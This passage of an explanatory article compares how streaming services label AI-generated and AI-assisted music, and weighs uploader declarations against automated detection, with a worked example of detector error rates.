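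| Tidal | Unclear | AI-generated tracks | No filter reported | Labels promised |

### One song, different labels

Because the services use different criteria, the same recording can carry a label on one and not on another. A song generated with Suno and released unchanged under an invented name meets the criteria of all five, if the service recognises it.

A singer who records her own voice over an AI-generated backing track can expect a label on Apple Music, because the backing is a material portion of the song. Deezer's policy treats the song as AI-assisted and leaves it untagged. YouTube's criterion is harder to apply, since her vocals are real but a model may have written and played everything else. She would probably not get Spotify's badge, because her profile shouldn't look AI-generated.

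If a band records an album without AI but gives it an AI-generated cover, only Apple requires a tag. The label would be accurate for the artwork, but a listener who sees "Made With AI" next to an album might assume it refers to the music. Apple could prevent this by showing which part the label describes.

These differences make it hard to compare services by how much AI music they label. Apple could label far more releases than Deezer even if both received the same music. The shared "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels that the industry groups have proposed would help if the services also agreed on where to draw the line between them. A service could then let listeners hide only "AI-Generated" music, or hide both kinds.

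### Should uploaders declare AI, or should services detect it?

Apple's system starts with whoever delivers a song stating whether AI was used to make it. Deezer and YouTube use software to check the recording for signs of AI.

Disclosure's main strength is that it can cover things that leave no trace in the sound, such as who wrote a tune that a human band then played. This makes it better suited to Apple's broad rule and to AI-assisted music in general.

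The main weakness of relying on a declaration is that people can lie or make mistakes. The declaration also has to pass from the artist to a distributor and then to the service, and each may understand "a material portion" differently. A producer who used AI to restore an old vocal recording might honestly answer either way.

Detection works without the uploader's cooperation. Someone who uploads thousands of generated songs to collect royalties won't disclose that they used AI, but the traces left by the decoder may still reveal it. But detectors make mistakes, so an artist who never used AI may have to prove it.

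Suppose a service receives 1,000 tracks, of which 400 are AI-generated, and uploaders declare 100 of those. A filter based only on declarations would leave 300 AI tracks in search. A detector that catches 99% of AI tracks would leave only four, but with a false positive rate of 0.5% it would also hide three of the 600 human-made tracks. If the 400 tracks came from an unfamiliar generator and the detector missed 60% of them, as the published peak-based detector did with one version of Udio, 240 would remain, only slightly fewer than with declarations.

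The more a service penalises AI music, the less it can rely on uploaders to declare it. On Apple Music, an uploader who declares a track gets a label but, from what Apple has announced, keeps the royalties. On Tidal, the uploader would lose all income from the track, so Tidal's rule will probably need detection to work. A filter like Deezer's would probably need it too, because an uploader who declares a song as AI-generated would lose some of its potential audience.

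A service can combine the two methods, as Apple appears to be doing. If an uploader declares a song fully AI-generated but the detector doesn't flag it, the song may come from a new generator, and the service can use it to train the detector.

The opposite disagreement is harder to settle. If the uploader declares that a song contains no AI but the detector flags it, the uploader may be lying or the detector may be wrong. The service then needs other evidence, such as project files, and a person to review it. Apple's suppliers could face this problem when Apple's tool contradicts their tags. Deezer's artists already face a similar problem, except that Deezer's tool classifies their music before anyone asks them how they made it.
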